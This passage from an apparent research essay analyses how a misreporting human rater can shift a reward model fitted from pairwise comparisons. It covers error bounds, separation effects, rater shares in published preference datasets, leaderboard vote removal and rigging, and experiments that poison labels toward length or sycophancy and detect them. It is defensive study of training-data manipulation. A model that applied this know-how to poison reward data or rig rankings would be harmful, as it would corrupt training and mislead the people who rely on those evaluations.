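Each bracket equals Δ·x_i times the average slope of the sigmoid between the old and new log-odds. The left-hand side is therefore MΔ, where M is the matrix H with each slope replaced by this average. The influence prediction is H⁻¹ times the right-hand side, which equals H⁻¹MΔ, so its error is H⁻¹(M − H)Δ.

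Now suppose that no comparison's log-odds move by more than c. A fraction u of the way through the move, each slope is at most e^(uc) times its starting value, and the average of e^(uc) for u between 0 and 1 is (e^c − 1)/c. The average slopes can fall below the starting ones too, but by a smaller proportion. If the size of a vector v is ‖v‖ = √(vᵀHv), then

‖prediction − Δ‖ ≤ [ (e^c − 1)/c − 1 ] ‖Δ‖.

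The relative error is at most 5% when c is 0.1, 11% when it is 0.2, 30% when it is 0.5 and 72% when it is 1. This measure combines the movements of all the compared reward gaps and gives the most weight to near-even pairs, so the error on one lopsided pair can be larger than the overall figure.

The technique comes from *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2010), which adapts a tool from convex optimization. A self-concordant function's second derivative bounds its third, which makes Newton's method easy to analyze. The logistic loss does not meet the standard definition, but its third derivative never exceeds its second in absolute value. Bach uses this bound to derive the factor e^c and a remainder of the same form as the one above. In his version, c is the length of the shift times the length of the longest feature difference, a product at least as large as the largest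 change in any comparison's log-odds.

The limit often overstates the error. In the earlier example of advice to see a doctor, the feature's weight rose from 0 to 1.10, so the limit on the error is 82%. But the influence formula predicts 1.00, which is only 9% too low.

Finding c exactly requires a refit, but there is a shortcut when each response has its own reward and the rater changes labels on a single pair. By the maximum principle, that pair's gap moves at least as far as any other, so its exact shift g is also the c in the argument above. The shift equals the number of changed labels times an effective resistance, computed with the averaged slopes in place of the original ones. If ĝ is the predicted shift, and both are positive, it follows that

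log(1 + ĝ) ≤ g ≤ −log(1 − ĝ),

where the upper limit applies if ĝ is below 1. A predicted shift of 0.1 means a real one between 0.095 and 0.105, and a prediction of 0.5 means one between 0.41 and 0.69. When 30 false labels raised A's wins from 950 to 980, the prediction was 0.63 and the exact shift 0.95, just under the upper limit of 1.00.

The direction of the error depends on whether the misreport moves the predicted probabilities toward one half or away from it. Moving them toward one half makes H larger, so each further label has less effect, and moving them away does the opposite. One misreport can do both, as when a rater favors length in a pool that already rewards it slightly. The probabilities move away from one half for pairs in which the longer response was ahead, but toward one half for a pair in which the shorter response was ahead because it cited a source. The shift then slows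 or accelerates depending on which kind of pair contributes more to H in the direction of the shift.

### Removing comparisons is less predictable than relabeling them

Removing or adding comparisons changes H immediately, so a small c no longer guarantees a small error. Suppose one rater supplied half of 1,000 comparisons and picked A 52% of the time, while the others picked it 48% of the time. Removing that rater moves the reward gap from 0 to −0.08, but the influence estimate of the change is −0.04, half the true value. If a misreport moved the gap equally far, the estimate would be off by at most 4%.

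Koh and colleagues tested removal on groups of training examples chosen to make influence estimates as inaccurate as possible, and on random groups for comparison. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. In some of the chosen groups, the examples shared a feature value or belonged to one cluster, and in others they all had a large influence on the same test item. The five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases.

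After removing each group, they refitted a logistic regression and compared the predicted and actual changes in test predictions, test losses and the loss on the removed examples. The rank correlations were 0.89 to 0.99, but the predicted changes were usually smaller than the actual ones and could be far off in absolute terms.

They also constructed two datasets on which the predicted effects no longer rank the real ones well. The first had 120 points from two overlapping clouds in 60 dimensions. They picked the pairs of points for which influence and a Newton step gave the most different directions for the change in weights. They then chose a test item for which the two predictions were nearly uncorrelated across pairs, and for some pairs had opposite signs. The second dataset had repeated points on two perpendicular axes. If the removed copies supply most of the curvature along their axis,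 the remaining data barely constrain the estimate in that direction, so a group with a small predicted effect can have a large real one.

Both counterexamples depend on a gap between influence and the Newton step. That gap is zero for relabeling with fixed features, so a misreport cannot produce either one. The second still matters to a developer who is considering discarding a rater. If that rater made nearly all the comparisons on some feature, influence can badly understate the change in the feature's weight.

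### How the errors grow with the size of the group

Earlier guarantees for influence and Newton steps assumed that the curvature stays above a fixed positive level for every possible set of weights. Logistic regression violates this assumption because the curvature falls toward zero as the weights grow and the predictions approach certainty. A penalty on large weights restores the assumption, but Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that with a penalty of typical size, the earlier error bounds get worse as the dataset grows. Their analysis, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, draws on Bach's technique and needs a lower limit on the curvature only near the end of the Newton step.

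They work out the rates for a logistic regression with n examples and d features, from which an analyst removes k examples. The features are independent standard normal variables, the best-fitting weights stay about the same length as n grows, and both k and d are far smaller than √n. The labels need not follow the logistic model. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the errors are:

| Distance | Average over random groups | Worst group |
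|---|---|---|
| Newton step to refit | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence to Newton step | (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² | (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² |

When there are many more features than removed examples, the second distance is about √(d/k) times the first. Nearly all of influence's error then comes from ignoring the curvature lost with the removed examples. Misreporting removes no curvature, so it avoids this part of the error. The general theorem behind the first row relies only on the slope and curvature of the new loss, so it also covers relabeling, although the rates in the table are for removal.

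The worst group's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to its share, k/n. When k is much larger than d, the relative error of the Newton step is therefore also proportional to this share. The same is true of the two-response formula, whose relative error for small shares is about α|2p − 1|/(2p), regardless of the number of comparisons. Collecting more data therefore does not bring the shift closer to proportionality if the rater's share stays the same.

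The assumptions are hard for reward models to meet. With 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, and the number of comparisons, n, would have to be far larger. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no abrupt change when n is smaller. One of their experiments used 65,536 examples and 512 features, so n was below d², and the Newton step was still much more accurate than influence.

A full Newton step requires a new matrix inverse for every group. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a correction that needs less computation. It divides each example's influence by 1 − h to account for the curvature lost when that one example is removed. Here h is the example's leverage, σ(θ·x)(1 − σ(θ·x)) xᵀH⁻¹x, which is the fraction of the curvature in its own direction that the example supplies. Without a penalty, the leverages in a dataset add up to the number of features. With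 ten comparisons per feature, they therefore average 10%, which is large enough for the correction to matter.

In tests that removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data from image, sound and email datasets, the rescaled predictions were close to the refits, while the plain influence predictions were usually too small. On photographs of cats and dogs, plain influence also ranked the groups incorrectly. If all examples have similar leverage, the correction multiplies every prediction by about the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. This probably explains much of the strong correlation that Koh and colleagues found.

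Rescaling each example separately does not account for the curvature lost when a whole group is removed. In the pool of ten raters, each of the 1,000 comparisons has a leverage of only 0.001, so the rescaled prediction for removing the tenth rater is still −0.217, while the true effect is −0.245. Rubinstein and Hopkins later added a second factor, n/(n − k), which here is the same as the earlier division by 0.9 and gives the Newton figure. Neither factor applies when predicting the effect of a misreport, because all the comparisons stay in the pool.

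### When no finite estimate exists

All these results assume that both fits are finite. Under separation, some reward gap can grow forever without lowering the likelihood, so no finite reward maximizes it.

Butler and Whelan give a test for models in which every response has its own reward. An arrow runs from each response to every response it has beaten at least once, and a finite estimate exists exactly when every response can be reached from every other by following arrows. Lester Ford stated an equivalent condition in 1957. However the responses are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. If one group won every comparison between them, raising all its rewards by the same amount always improves the fit.

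If the arrows lead both ways between responses A and B, the fitted probability that A wins is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from A to B, it is 1. If they lead neither way, the data allow any probability.

A single false label can make an infinite reward gap finite. Suppose nine raters pick B over A in all 900 of their comparisons, and the tenth, if honest, would do the same in 100 more. The gap would then be infinite. If the tenth rater instead reports A once, the gap becomes log(1/999), or −6.91. Two false labels make it −6.21, and ten make it −4.60. The first false label changes the gap by an infinite amount but raises A's predicted win rate only from 0 to 0.1%.

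Such a label can also affect pairs on which the raters still agree unanimously. Suppose each pair among three responses is compared 100 times, A wins all of its comparisons, and B and C split theirs evenly. A's fitted lead over both is infinite. If one rater changes a single A-over-C label to C-over-A, the fit puts A 5.28 above C and 5.30 above B. A's lead over B becomes finite even though B has never beaten A, because B has beaten C and C has now beaten A.

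Withholding dissent has the opposite effect. Suppose the tenth rater would honestly have picked A five times and no other rater ever picked A. Honest labels give a gap of −5.29. If the tenth rater goes along with the majority instead, A never wins and no finite estimate exists.

A rater can make the estimate infinite only if the other raters' comparisons do not produce a finite estimate on their own. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, prove that adding observations to a logistic regression never turns a finite estimate into an infinite one. For a given number of added observations, the size of the estimate stays below a fixed limit, whatever their features and labels. But they cite a 1994 result by Andreas Christmann that an adversary can always produce an infinite estimate by replacing as many observations as lie in the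 overlap, the part of the data that prevents separation. For a pair with 950 wins for A and 50 for B, the adversary would replace the 50 wins for B.

Developers can themselves remove the dissenting labels that the fit needs when they clean the data. Čížek (2006), in *Trimmed Likelihood-based Estimation in Binary Regression Models*, explains that trimmed likelihood, a standard robust method that discards the worst-fitting observations, is unsuitable for yes-or-no outcomes because trimming causes separation. For the same 950-to-50 pair, discarding the worst-fitting 5% of labels would delete every win for B.

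Separation is unlikely with enough honest labels per pair. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a sufficient condition for avoiding it: the compared pairs connect all the responses, and each response in a compared pair beats the other at least once. For ten responses with reward gaps of up to 2.20 and 100 comparisons per pair, the paper's formula gives a probability of at most 0.24% that this condition fails. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that as the number of responses grows, Ford's condition holds with high probability if the comparisons connect them well.

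Typical preference datasets for language models have few comparisons per response, so if each response had its own reward, almost all the estimates would be infinite or undetermined. Shared features help because many different pairs then inform the same weight, but they do not rule out separation, in which some set of weights predicts every label correctly and the estimate is infinite. Such weights always exist if the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons.

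When no finite estimate exists, fitting software usually still reports a finite gap. Butler and Whelan note that iterative methods converge slowly or not at all in this case, and that the lack of a finite estimate is the usual reason they reach their iteration limit. The reported gap and any shift calculated from it therefore depend on when the software stopped.

### Extreme feature differences

A rater can also push weights toward zero with very few labels if a pair has an extreme feature difference. Suppose length is the only feature. In 1,000 comparisons, one response is 100 words longer, and the longer one wins 731 times, which gives a weight of 1.00 per hundred words. In one more comparison, the difference is 10,000 words. If the rater picks the longer response, the weight stays at 1.00, because the model already predicted that choice with near certainty. If the rater picks the shorter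 one, the weight falls to 0.54. Three such labels reduce it to 0.01.

Croux and colleagues prove that adding two observations per feature can always bring every weight as close to zero as desired. The two observations have the same extreme value of the feature but opposite labels, so any sizable weight makes one of them very improbable. In their demonstration, which used 39 measurements of whether breathing in constricted the blood vessels of the fingers, a single badly placed observation drove both weights toward zero. They add that this failure is harder to notice than an infinite estimate because the standard errors do not become very large.

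Misreporting alone can have this effect only if the rater happens to receive an extreme pair, but a rater with some control over the pairs may be able to create one.

The table shows how the shift depends on the rater's share. Each example has two responses and a rater who always reports A but whose honest reports would have matched the other raters'.

| Regime | When it occurs | Effect of doubling the share | Example |
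|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | No comparison's log-odds move by more than about 0.2 | The shift roughly doubles | Others pick A 50% of the time: 0.02 at a 1% share, 0.04 at 2% |
| Slowing | A larger shift moves probabilities mainly toward one half | The shift less than doubles | Others pick A 5% of the time: 1.17 at a 10% share, 1.79 at 20% |
| Accelerating | A larger shift moves probabilities mainly away from one half | The shift more than doubles | Others pick A 95% of the time: 0.30 at a 25% share, 0.72 at 50% |
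| No finite value | The truthful or the misreported labels are separated | Not defined | Others never pick A: one false label makes an infinite gap finite |

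## What real comparison data show

The formulas for the shift require the rater's share of the data. The most active raters have supplied around 10% of the data in some published preference datasets and well under 1% in others.

### Raters' shares in published datasets

Individual raters contribute the largest shares of the data when the raters are a small team of contractors. OpenAI trained WebGPT, a language model that answered questions by searching the web, on data from 56 contractors. According to *WebGPT* (2021), the five most active supplied about half of the data, an average of 10% each. That data includes both comparisons and demonstrations, in which contractors answered questions themselves, so a contractor's share of the comparisons alone may have been higher or lower.

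Anthropic's HH-RLHF data were also concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, early on, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. The researchers decided which of these workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They did not screen workers for agreement with anyone else's choices, so a worker who wrote well but misreported could have passed. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted all other comparisons equally, so α measures a worker's weight directly. The main dataset grew to 140,000 comparisons, of which 4% is 5,600, but the group of workers changed during the project, so the early concentration may not describe the final data.

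Later datasets have more raters. *HelpSteer* (2023), from Nvidia, used about 200 annotators for 37,120 samples, an average share of 0.5% each. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people who held 8,011 conversations with language models, an average share of 0.07% each. Both projects collected ratings of single responses, which a developer can convert into comparisons.

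PRISM's design also limited the share of comparisons that any one rater could supply. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations of two to ten turns. The first turn offered up to four responses, or six pairs, and each later turn offered two responses, or one pair. Someone who held six ten-turn conversations would have supplied 90 of roughly 67,000 pairs, or 0.13%. The earlier example of a PRISM rater who wrote only about abortion assumed a share of 1%. With 0.13%, that rater's local share would be about 3% instead of 25%, and the feature's weight would shift by 0.07 instead of 0.51.

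Without such a limit, one worker's share can be far above the average. Koh and colleagues studied MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs that 380 crowdworkers helped write. The average worker supplied 0.26% of the examples, but the most prolific supplied 35,000, or 8.9%. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) reports similar concentration in three crowdsourced datasets of image descriptions, questions and answers, and verifications. In each dataset, the busiest 20% of workers did about 90% of the work, and workers in the top 1% did about 1% apiece.

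The table applies the two-response formula to these shares. It assumes that the rater always reports A, that their honest labels would have matched everyone else's, and that their comparisons are spread evenly over the pairs.

| Dataset | Rater | Share | Shift if others pick A 50% of the time | Shift if others pick A 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Average of the top 5 | 10% | 0.20 | 1.17 |
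| HH-RLHF | Average of the top 20 or so | 4% | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer | Average of about 200 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| PRISM | Average of 1,500 | 0.07% | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Agreement rates give a rough idea of which column is more realistic. WebGPT's labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, 84% of labelers would have preferred the more popular answer in each pair. A contractor who supplied 10% of the labels could then shift the reward gap by 0.53 by always picking the less popular answer, or by 0.12 by always picking the more popular one. Real data mix near-unanimous pairs with evenly split ones, so some shifts would be larger and others smaller.

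### Datasets that combine several labels

For the most recent of Nvidia's datasets, a rater's share of the data is a poor guide to their influence. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,400 annotators for 40,476 samples, so the average share is below 0.02%. But the researchers collected three to five annotations per sample, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three annotations closest to one another, discarded the sample if those three still differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. They excluded samples that rounded to zero from reward-model training.

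Under these rules, annotations on opposite sides can pass the two-point limit only if they are −1 and 1, and any mixture of three such values rounds to zero. Every sample used for training therefore has three annotations that favor the same response. If a sample has three or four annotators, one of them can remove it but cannot reverse the winner. With five, one annotator can choose the winner only if the other four split evenly. A single annotator can also remove a sample by marking neither response as valid, because Wang and colleagues dropped every sample with such a mark. A misreport in this dataset therefore mostly changes which comparisons the fit includes rather than which response wins.

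A rater can supply a much larger share of a small subset than of the whole dataset. The multilingual part has 8,063 samples, of which 2.1%, or about 170, are in Indonesian. An annotator who labeled all the Indonesian samples would supply up to a third of their retained annotations, but a negligible share of the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues do not report how many samples individual annotators labeled.

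Raters from the same vendor may also behave alike. In this dataset, Scale AI managed the annotators for 80% of the samples, and the translation company Translated managed those for the rest, which were multilingual. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts of −2 or 2, while Translated's more often gave slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, and that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses. If training is the reason, an instruction from Scale AI could have the same effect as misreporting by a single rater who judged 80% of the samples.

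### Removing votes from leaderboards

Huang et al., Koh et al., and Min et al. ran some of the closest experiments to the problem of a misreporting rater, but none varied one rater's share of the comparisons while keeping the pairs fixed. Their results need some adapting before they apply to the shift in the pooled reward.

Huang and colleagues studied leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model that gives each chatbot, not each response, its own reward, and ranks the chatbots by reward. Huang and colleagues used the influence estimates and refits mentioned earlier to look for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. For comparison, they removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times per dataset.

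| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Percentage | Leader unchanged after random 1% removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77 of 100 trials |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 100 of 100 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100 of 100 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100 of 100 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100 of 100 |
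| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 100 of 100 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100 of 100 |

The method can miss smaller sets, so the counts of removed votes are upper limits on the number needed.

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two votes that decided their order, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker chatbot. Removing such a loss raises the runner-up's score more than removing a loss to an equal would, because the fitted model gave the runner-up a high probability of beating the weaker chatbot.

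Relabeling those two votes would also have changed the leader. Turning a chatbot's loss into a win is the same as removing the loss and adding a win, and adding a win never lowers the chatbot's score relative to any other's. A visitor who had cast both votes, 0.003% of the total, could therefore have decided which chatbot came first by changing them.

The two models were nearly tied, so this result does not show that two votes can shift a reward gap very far. The random removals give an estimate of how close the models were. Removing 1% of votes at random typically changes a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, since the change grows with the square root of the fraction removed. If the lead changed hands in 23% of trials, the original gap was about 0.7 times that typical change, or 7% of a standard error. Huang and colleagues also tried removing 0.1% at random, which left the leader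 in place 97% of the time and gives an estimate of 6% by the same calculation. If each model had about 5,000 votes, the standard error would be at least 0.04 and the gap around 0.003. The honest votes had not established which model was better, and a few more of them could also have reversed the order.

Huang and colleagues tested the role of close scores by deleting every vote that involved the second-place model. Changing the leader then required removing 38 votes instead of 2. Deleting all votes that involved the second- to fifth-place models raised the number to 63, which is still only 0.1% of the votes but more than 30 times the original number. Close scores also explain why removing one vote was enough to change which models were in the top 10 or the top 20, while changing the top 3 required removing 29.

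Confidence intervals do not remove the sensitivity. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that treats models as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, and removing 29 votes changed which models tied for first. A small change in the data can make or break a tie when two intervals barely overlap or barely miss.

MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its carefully designed questions and its expert judges, most of them graduate students. The judges' expertise cannot fully explain this, because the version with an AI judge was also among the most stable. MT-bench also compares only six models, so their scores may be further apart.

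MT-bench is the only leaderboard for which the number of human judges is known. Its 58 judges cast an average of 58 votes each, or 1.7% of the total. On a pair with even odds, relabeling a vote changes the balance equation by 1, while removing it changes the equation by only 0.5, so about 46 relabeled votes might have the same effect as the 92 removals. An average judge probably did not cast 46 votes that could be relabeled to hurt the leader or help the runner-up, since many of their votes would concern the other four models or already go the desired way. A judge with several times the average number of votes might have cast enough.

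### Random and added votes

Careless voting has also changed leaderboard positions. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) replaced 10% of votes with random ones, and two of the three models in the study moved by up to five ranks, according to Huang and colleagues.

This relabeling experiment has the same expected effect as one rater who supplies 10% of the comparisons and flips a coin on each. On a pair where the others pick A 60% of the time, such a rater lowers A's rate to 59% and the score gap from 0.41 to 0.36. If the others pick A 90% of the time, the rate falls to 86% and the gap from 2.20 to 1.82, and A stays ahead in both cases. If the random votes were spread evenly over all models, every gap would shrink but most of the order would stay the same, except among models with nearly equal scores. Moves of up to five ranks are therefore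 more likely where many models are close together, or where the random votes fall mainly on a few models and pull only their scores toward the middle. In the second case, random votes make up well over 10% of the comparisons involving those models.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), by Rui Min and others, showed that adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones, a share of around 0.02%, could significantly change the top rankings. Unlike the votes in the study of careless voting, these were meant to change a model's rank. The pairs were not fixed, and some of the added votes did not involve the model whose rank they changed, as in the earlier color example.

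Huang and colleagues found no such indirect effect when they removed votes. In every case on Chatbot Arena, all the removed votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places. This fits the maximum principle described earlier, which implies that indirect votes can change a ranking but that fewer direct votes are needed.

### Crowdworkers with large and small shares

The leaderboard studies treat votes individually. Koh and colleagues instead measured the effect of all the examples from each crowdworker in the MultiNLI dataset. The workers read a sentence and wrote others that agreed with it, contradicted it or were neutral, and models learn to tell these three relations apart. Koh and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to averaged word representations, and the model was right 50.4% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. They then estimated how removing each worker's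 examples would change the loss, a measure of prediction error, on test data. The estimates ranked workers much as refitting the model without their examples did, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86.

The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence. The most prolific worker's 35,000 examples had a large negative influence, but the paper is inconsistent about what that means. The main text says test performance got worse after the researchers removed these examples and refitted the model, but an appendix says the worker had lowered performance on many genres.

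A rater's effect depends on the average change per comparison as well as on α, so this does not contradict the formulas. That average can be positive, negative or zero, and in MultiNLI it evidently varied a great deal. Workers who improved predictions for fiction tended to worsen them for travel writing and government documents, or the reverse, even when they had written similar amounts for each. Because such effects can offset each other across genres, a large contributor can have a small total effect.

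Size did predict influence in one of the same paper's datasets, where sentences about chemicals and diseases were labeled by 28 short programs. Each program could either abstain or give one fixed answer. One might answer only that a chemical causes a disease, and another only that it does not. A program that labeled more sentences had more influence on test examples with its own answer, but a more accurate program did not. These programs resemble a rater who always reports A. Because each is as biased as possible toward one answer, the differences between their effects come largely from how many examples they label.

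Both results concern removing data. The MultiNLI workers also wrote the examples, so a worker's influence includes the effect of their topics and vocabulary, which would stay in the data if only their labels changed. Both results also use test loss, which can stay the same while individual predictions move in opposite directions. They support distinguishing a rater's share of the data from the direction of their labels, but they do not show how much a reward gap would shift.

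### Biased labels in a language-model reward model

Min and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a single misreporting rater. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and, in 20% of them, labeled the longer response as the winner every time. This changed 6.56% of all the labels, because the longer response had already won in the rest of that 20%. The resulting dataset is the same as if one rater had labeled that 20% and always picked the longer response. They tested only this one share, so the experiment cannot show whether the shift in reward is proportional to the rater's share.

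About a third of the labels within the 20% changed, so the original raters had picked the longer response about 67% of the time. The formula predicts that the biased rule raises the overall rate to about 74%, which shifts the log-odds in favor of length by 0.32.

The trained reward models moved in the same direction. On test comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter response, accuracy fell from 58.5% with the original labels to 49.9% with the biased ones. Where people had preferred the longer response, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.9%. So overall, the share of pairs in which the longer response received the higher reward rose from 42% to 47%.

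The baseline model, trained on the original labels, matched people's choices in only 49% of the test comparisons, no better than chance. It scored the shorter response higher about 58% of the time, regardless of which one people had chosen, although people had picked the longer one in 57% of the pairs. Because the model had learned so little about these preferences, it is weak evidence for how far a misreport would shift a model that had learned them well.

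A second experiment simulated raters who favor sycophantic responses, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Min and colleagues had two AI models score each response for sycophancy. They reversed a label when the winner scored slightly less sycophantic than the loser, which changed 4.17% of the labels. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 55.6% on pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic response, and stayed at 74.0% on pairs in which they had preferred the more sycophantic one. The first group had only 171 pairs, so the fall amounts to 12 pairs.

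To find the altered labels, Min and colleagues scored each training comparison by its estimated influence on the loss for a small set of trusted comparisons. The score ranked an altered label as more suspicious than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other statistical methods reached about 60% at best.

The detector is useful for deciding which labels to check first, but not for correcting them automatically. When it caught 80% of the labels altered for length, it also flagged about a third of the unaltered ones. Because altered labels are rare, only about one in seven flagged labels would be altered. Reversing the most suspicious labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to as much as 64.1% where people preferred the shorter response, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% where they preferred the longer one.

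The results also depended heavily on the choice of trusted comparisons. For length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better response was shorter. With pairs in which the better response was longer, the detector ranked an altered label as more suspicious than an unaltered one only 20% of the time, much worse than guessing. The method identifies labels that conflict with the trusted comparisons, so someone must first decide what honest labels look like.

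Real data contain many doubtful labels even when nobody changes them deliberately. Min and colleagues had people recheck 100 random comparisons from the original HH-RLHF data, and the checkers judged 13 to be mislabeled. Among the 100 comparisons ranked most suspicious for length bias by the influence method, they judged 47 to be mislabeled. A crowdworker who provided 4% of the labels and changed a third of them would alter 1.3% of the dataset, which could be hard to notice from the overall error rate. But if the changes all favored one feature, they could shift its weight further than a larger number of errors that point in different directions and partly cancel.

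Accuracy is a limited measure of how far a rater shifts the reward. In another simulation, Min and colleagues scored each response with a weighted sum of human ratings from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. One simulated rater, Bob, labeled all 8,218 training pairs using poorly chosen weights, and an expert, Alice, labeled 432 test pairs using better ones. Revising Bob's weights with influence scores raised his agreement with Alice's labels by 15.8%, but raised the reward model's accuracy on her test pairs by only 2.2%.

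Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, so it can change much less than the reward gaps do, as it did in the earlier experiment with randomly swapped HH-RLHF labels. An experiment on one rater's share would therefore need to report the gaps.

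## Penalties, weight caps and medians as limits on the shift

Developers can turn comparisons into a reward by pooling them, but they can also penalize large rewards, cap each rater's weight, or fit a reward to each rater separately and combine the results. The table shows some of these methods applied to the ten-rater example. The tenth rater would truthfully pick A 70% of the time but always reports A. The other nine pick A 40% of the time or, in the lopsided variant, 98% of the time. Each arrow runs from the gap with truthful labels to the gap with the misreport.

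| Method | Gap, others pick A 40% | Shift | Gap, others pick A 98% | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | −0.28 → −0.16 | 0.12 | 2.94 → 3.89 | 0.95 |
| Pooled fit, penalty λ = 0.01 | −0.27 → −0.15 | 0.12 | 2.51 → 2.95 | 0.44 |
| Pooled fit, penalty λ = 0.1 | −0.20 → −0.11 | 0.09 | 1.43 → 1.55 | 0.12 |
| Average of separate fits, limited to ±5 | −0.28 → 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.49 → 3.91 | 0.42 |
| Median of separate fits | −0.41 → −0.41 | 0 | 3.78 → 3.78 | 0 |

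### Penalties on large rewards

To penalize a large reward gap r, a developer adds λr²/2 to the average loss, which is the negative log-likelihood per comparison. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For two responses, the balance equation becomes

σ(r) + λr = pooled rate.

The left-hand side now grows without limit, so the equation has a finite solution for any pooled rate. If every label favors A, the gap is 3.36 with λ = 0.01 and 1.63 with λ = 0.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the equivalent result for many features, where the penalty lowers the fitted totals by λ times the weights.

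To first order, the shift is α(q − t)/(s + λ), where s is the slope of the sigmoid at the fitted gap and λ is the penalty weight. On a nearly even pair, s is about 0.25, so a λ of 0.01 reduces the shift by only 4%, about as much as adding 20 wins and 20 losses to the pool of 1,000 would. On the lopsided pair, s is much smaller, and the same penalty halves the shift.

The penalty also shrinks honest estimates. When raters honestly pick A 95% of the time, a λ of 0.01 lowers the predicted rate to 92%, and a λ of 0.1 lowers it to 81%. The stronger penalty reduces the shift on the lopsided pair to 0.12, but it also halves the honest gap. Penalties also shrink the difference between near-unanimous and unanimous preferences. With λ = 0.01, a response that wins 99% of its comparisons gets a lead of 3.14, close to the 3.36 for one that always wins.

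The penalty shrinks the weights of rare features most, and those are the features where one rater can most easily have a high local share. In the earlier example of advice to see a doctor, only 500 of 100,000 comparisons tested the feature, and one rater's misreport raised its weight from 0 to 1.10. With λ = 0.01 on the average loss over the 100,000 comparisons, the penalty would reduce that weight to 0.11. It would also reduce the weight to 0.11 if every rater honestly favored the advice 75% of the time.

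Some developers add a fixed penalty to the total loss instead. The λ in the formula above then equals that penalty divided by the number of comparisons, so the protection weakens as the dataset grows. With either version, each extra label for A raises the gap, so a rater who wants a higher gap still benefits from exaggerating.

### Caps on a rater's weight

A cap limits the total weight of any one rater's comparisons. It has no effect in the ten-rater example because every rater supplies the same number. If the tenth rater instead supplied 900 comparisons, as many as the other nine combined, the misreport would shift the pooled gap by 0.65, from 0.20 to 0.85. Capping each rater at the weight of 100 comparisons would make each of the tenth rater's labels count one ninth as much and return the shift to 0.12.

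The cap also discards information when the prolific rater is honest. If all ten raters had the same preferences, it would raise the standard error by about 28%. Limiting how many pairs each person labels, as PRISM did, avoids that loss because other raters can label the remaining pairs. Without reliable rater identities, a person could get around either limit by using several accounts.

A cap on a rater's overall weight gives little protection when their local share is high. The rater in the doctor example supplied 1% of all comparisons, so a 1% cap would leave the shift at 1.10. A 0.5% cap would halve the weight of each of their labels but reduce the shift only to 0.69. If nobody else tests the feature, a cap has no effect on the feature's unpenalized weight, because multiplying every term in a balance equation by the same number does not change the solution. A cap helps when combined with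 a penalty, because it weakens the rater's comparisons relative to the penalty.

A developer could instead cap each rater's weight on each feature. This is feasible for a short list of features, such as length and citations, but hard for the thousands of unlabeled numbers inside a language model.

### Averages and medians of separate fits

If the developer fits each rater's comparisons separately, nine raters each have a gap of −0.41, and the tenth has a gap of 0.85 when reporting truthfully. If the tenth rater always reports A, that rater's gap becomes infinite, so the gaps must be limited before they are averaged. With a limit of ±5, the misreport moves the average by (5 − 0.85)/10, or 0.42. This is more than three times the pooled shift, and it puts A ahead.

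But on the lopsided pair, the average also moves by 0.42, less than half the pooled shift. Lowering the limit to ±2.06 would reduce the average's shift to 0.12, matching the pooled shift on the first pair. It would also clip the honest gap of any rater who picks one response more than 89% of the time.

Fitting each rater separately requires many comparisons per rater. PRISM's 1,500 participants supplied about 45 pairs each, too few to estimate 32 feature weights reliably. Many of these fits could have infinite or undetermined weights, so the results would depend heavily on the chosen limit or penalty.

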